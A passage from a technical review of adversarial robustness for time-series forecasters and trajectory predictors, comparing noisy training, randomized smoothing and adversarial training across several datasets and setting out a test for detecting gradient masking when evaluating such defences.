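| Road traffic | 0.6 | 30.9 | 29.6 | 27.9 | 27.2 |
| Road traffic | 1.4 | 56.1 | 49.1 | 50.5 | 46.4 |
| Exchange rates | 0 | 3.6 | 4.3 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
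| Exchange rates | 0.6 | 16.4 | 14.2 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Exchange rates | 1.4 | 24.3 | 23.0 | 21.5 | 19.1 |
| M4-Daily | 0 | 6.2 | 6.5 | 5.6 | 5.5 |
| M4-Daily | 0.6 | 24.7 | 20.9 | 8.4 | 8.5 |
| M4-Daily | 1.4 | 44.2 | 39.2 | 49.3 | 41.5 |

Noisy training accounted for most of the gain in robustness at moderate attack budgets. Smoothing alone made almost no difference on the electricity data, and on the road traffic data it raised the error on clean inputs by a quarter. At the largest budget on M4-Daily, the forecaster with noisy training did worse than the undefended one.

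Noisy training also reduced the clean error averaged over all forecast steps, from 2.4% to 1.8% on exchange rates and from 7.5% to 6.7% on electricity. But for the first day of the exchange-rate forecast, the clean error rose from 0.8% to 1.3%.

The certificates explain little of this. The budget of 0.6 for the electricity data is six times the noise level, so even if the guarantee held exactly for proportional noise, it would allow an event with a probability of 0.5 to become practically certain or impossible. For the other data, the budget is 1.2 times the noise level, which would allow a probability of 0.9 to fall to 0.53.

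A variant for systems that update their forecasts adds the noise to later values instead of the history. Yoon and colleagues appended one false reading and measured how far the rest of the forecast moved. When the false reading was double the true one, exchange-rate forecasts moved by 15.0% without a defence, 10.1% with this smoothing and 3.6% with noisy training. But when the reading was correct, smoothing raised the movement from 0.3% to 2.4%. A forecaster that ignored all new data would score perfectly on this measure. The variant also feeds back average forecasts instead of sampled values, so uncertainty no longer builds up from step to step as it does in DeepAR.

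### Adversarial training with a learned attacker

Adversarial training poses a problem with an attack inside it:

minimise over θ the average of max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(θ; x + δ, y)

where θ stands for the network's weights and y for the recorded future. The inner search finds a damaging perturbation for each training example, and the outer one adjusts the weights to predict well in spite of it. Each update of the weights therefore costs several gradient steps on the input. If the inner search is weak, the forecaster learns to resist only weak attacks.

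Liu and colleagues replace the inner search with a perturbation generator, the same component as in the random version of their attack. Training alternates between adjusting the generator to increase the average squared distance between sampled and recorded futures, and adjusting the forecaster to give the recorded future a higher probability given the perturbed history. In training, the generator altered at most about five series on average. It could also alter the series under attack, because a defender doesn't know the attacker's target.

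The table gives the weighted quantile loss without an attack and, after the arrow, the loss when the deterministic attack controls nine series. Smoothing here is applied to a forecaster already trained with noise, and both the training and the smoothing use 10% noise.

| Data | No defence | Noisy training | Noisy training and smoothing | Learned attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.285 → 0.828 | 0.229 → 0.841 | 0.218 → 0.833 | 0.215 → 0.750 |
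| Road traffic | 0.228 → 0.464 | 0.157 → 0.406 | 0.153 → 0.424 | 0.184 → 0.197 |
| Taxi rides | 1.214 → 2.561 | 1.214 → 2.553 | 1.257 → 2.542 | 1.045 → 2.237 |
| Wikipedia views | 0.165 → 0.628 | 0.087 → 0.436 | 0.080 → 0.445 | 0.233 → 0.219 |

Training against the learned attacker almost cancelled the effect of the attack on road traffic. On Wikipedia views it also gave the lowest loss under attack, but it raised the clean loss by 42%. Noisy training reduced the loss on road traffic in absolute terms, but the attack then multiplied that loss by 2.6 instead of 2.0. Smoothing added almost no benefit to noisy training. No certificate helps at these attack budgets, because an attacker who used the full budget on a single series would exceed the noise level by a factor of at least 49.

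On the electricity data, whether the defence helped depends on the measure. Under the same attack, training against the learned attacker lowered the quantile loss from 0.828 to 0.750 but raised the relative error of the average forecast from 101% to 125%. The attack targets the average forecast, so by that measure the defence made the attack more effective. The defence worked better against the random attack, which resembles the one used in training. With seven series altered, it reduced the relative error from 132% to 84%.

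Training against the learned attacker fails more clearly on Informer, the point forecaster. With nine series under attack, Informer's squared error was 1.31 without a defence, 0.83 with noisy training and 2.18 after training against the learned attacker. Liu and colleagues report this result in an appendix and don't explain it. The defence therefore needs testing on each new type of forecaster.

### Adversarial training for trajectory predictors

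Cao and colleagues use their Deterministic Attack, which fixes the latent code at its mean, as the inner search. They add three things to the training:

- a penalty on the distance between the network's internal summaries of the clean and perturbed paths;
- ordinary training on clean paths alongside the perturbed ones;
- extra training paths, generated with a model of how a car moves.

The first two address a problem specific to models that generate output from an input and a random code. If the input becomes too noisy, the model can learn to use only the code. Cao and colleagues demonstrated this with a model that was given one quarter of an image of a handwritten digit and generated the rest. After training on adversarially perturbed quarters, the model generated the same digit for a given random code, regardless of what the quarter showed.

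With a limit of 1 metre, training on the Deterministic Attack alone gave the small version of AgentFormer an error of 4.35 metres under attack and 2.55 metres on clean data. The three additions lowered these errors to 3.82 and 2.11 metres, improving clean accuracy about as much as robustness. The clean error was then close to the 2.05 metres from ordinary training. For the full AgentFormer, the complete method lowered the error under attack from 8.57 to 2.86 metres but raised the clean error from 1.86 to 1.95 metres. For Social-GAN, the error under attack fell from 20.15 to 6.94 metres. In a test with a planner, attacks caused ten collisions with the ordinary AgentFormer and none with the defended one.

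These gains may not hold against other attacks, because the main test used the same kind of attack as the training, with 20 steps instead of two. The defended AgentFormer's error was 2.73 metres at a limit of 0.5 metres and 2.86 at 1 metre, with a separate model trained for each limit. The difference may be small because the models are robust, or because the mean code has become a poor guide to the sampled paths. An attack through sampled codes, with many draws per step, would distinguish these explanations.

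### How randomness hides a weakness

Gradient masking means that a defence makes the attacker's gradient useless without making the forecaster much less sensitive. Added noise can do this on its own. Suppose the expected statistic responds linearly to the input, and the noise in a gradient from a single future has R times the squared length of the exact gradient. If the attacker averages L such gradients and spends the whole budget in the resulting direction, the attack achieves roughly

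1/√(1 + R/L)

of the greatest possible shift. Now suppose a defence raises R from 400 to 1,600 and leaves the exact gradient unchanged:

| Futures per gradient (L) | Share of the greatest shift, R = 400 | Share of the greatest shift, R = 1,600 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 2.5% |
| 50 | 33% | 17% |
| 1,000 | 85% | 62% |
| 10,000 | 98% | 93% |

At L = 50, the defence appears to halve the damage only because it makes the test harder to run. A search with many short steps also averages out some of the noise, so it can partly make up for a small L.

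Smoothing also makes the forecaster itself less sensitive to small input changes, because averaging over nearby inputs flattens sharp responses. A low error under attack can therefore come from this lower sensitivity, a noisier gradient or both.

The remedy is expectation over transformation, which means averaging the gradient over every random element of the system, including the defence's own:

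∇E[χ] ≈ (1/L) Σₗ ∇χ(g(x + δ + sζ⁽ˡ⁾, η⁽ˡ⁾))

Here g computes a future from an input and the sampled noise η, and each future gets its own smoothing noise ζ. If the noise is scaled in proportion to the perturbed readings, the program must also differentiate through that scaling.

Smoothing even gives the attacker a new gradient estimator. Step 1 of the proof holds for any statistic with a finite average, so

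∇E[χ] ≈ (1/(Ls)) Σₗ (χₗ − β) ζ⁽ˡ⁾

where β is a baseline. This needs no derivative of the network or the statistic. It works for threshold statistics and for forecasters such as Chronos that round their input, so smoothing removes an obstacle that had protected them from gradient attacks. The estimate is noisy, though. With 168 readings and a roughly normal forecast, the attacker needs at least about 168 futures before the signal matches the noise.

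### The test

1. Attack the complete system, with the defence switched on, and average the gradient over all its randomness.
2. Raise L and the number of steps separately, for example tenfold each, until the damage stops growing.
3. Search again along a deterministic path, with the smoothing noise off and any latent code at its mean. Then evaluate the perturbation on the complete random system.
4. Transfer an attack. Find a perturbation on the undefended forecaster, or on a separately trained copy of the defended one, and apply it to the defended forecaster.
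5. Remove the budget. The attacker can now replace the history with any other, so the attack should reach any target that some real history produces.
6. Report the strongest result for each input, on fresh noise draws, next to the clean error.

A mismatch between these results usually points to a fault in the attack:

| Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Damage keeps growing with L | The reported robustness is partly gradient noise |
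| The deterministic or transferred attack does more damage than the direct one | The direct attack has a poor gradient |
| A larger budget does less damage | The search has failed, or the attacker optimised against a different system |
| An unlimited budget doesn't reach the target | The search has failed, or the forecaster ignores its input |
| An attack exceeds a certificate | The certificate or the smoothing code contains an error |

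The tester can swap the histories of two very different households and check that the forecasts change, to rule out a forecaster that ignores its input. The tester can also run the defended forecaster with its added noise switched off. If the attack becomes much stronger, the noise was either flattening the response or hiding the gradient, and step 3 shows which.

Yoon and colleagues meet the first requirement, but they report no results for larger L or for transferred attacks. Liu and colleagues don't say whether their attack averaged over the smoothing noise.

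### Smoothing for trajectory predictors

In *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*, Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) applied smoothing to Trajectron++ and another predictor, ADAPT, using data from left turns in a driving simulator (L-GAP) and from German roundabouts (rounD). They ran each predictor on 20 noisy copies of the observed path and averaged the results. They added the noise either to the positions or to the car's controls, and in the second case used a vehicle model to turn the noisy controls back into a path. The attack also altered the controls, and moved the path by up to 0.25, 0.5 or 1 metre.

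The table shows the average displacement error in metres, with clean data before the arrow and the 1-metre attack after it. The smoothing noise is 0.25 metres, or its equivalent in the controls.

| Predictor and data | No smoothing | Noise in positions | Noise in controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++, left turns | 0.47 → 2.06 | 0.47 → 2.02 | 0.64 → 2.56 |
| ADAPT, left turns | 1.17 → 2.95 | 1.42 → 2.72 | 1.16 → 1.43 |
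| Trajectron++, roundabouts | 0.12 → 6.34 | 0.34 → 2.71 | 0.53 → 4.88 |
| ADAPT, roundabouts | 0.54 → 0.75 | 1.50 → 1.64 | 0.49 → 0.57 |

No single kind of noise worked for both predictors. Noise in the controls helped ADAPT without reducing its clean accuracy, but made Trajectron++ worse on left turns. On roundabouts, training Trajectron++ with noise in the controls lowered its error under the 1-metre attack further, to 1.10 metres, but its clean error of 0.38 metres was still more than three times the original.

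Part of the improvement may come from the averaging. The formula, as Schumann and colleagues write it, averages 20 separately sampled paths, which brings each result closer to the mean path even without noise in the input. A fair comparison would also average 20 paths from the unsmoothed predictor.

The results also show a larger attack budget doing less damage, which is a warning sign. For ADAPT on left turns, with 1 metre of noise in the positions, the error was 6.58 metres on clean data and 6.21, 6.00 and 5.72 metres as the budget rose. An attacker maximising the smoothed predictor's error could have achieved 6.58 metres by leaving the path unchanged, so these perturbations were far from the worst case for that predictor. Schumann and colleagues interpret a weaker link between budget and error as a benefit of smoothing. It could equally mean that the attack targeted the unsmoothed predictor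 and transferred poorly. Rerunning the attack with the gradient averaged over the 20 noisy copies would show which explanation is right.
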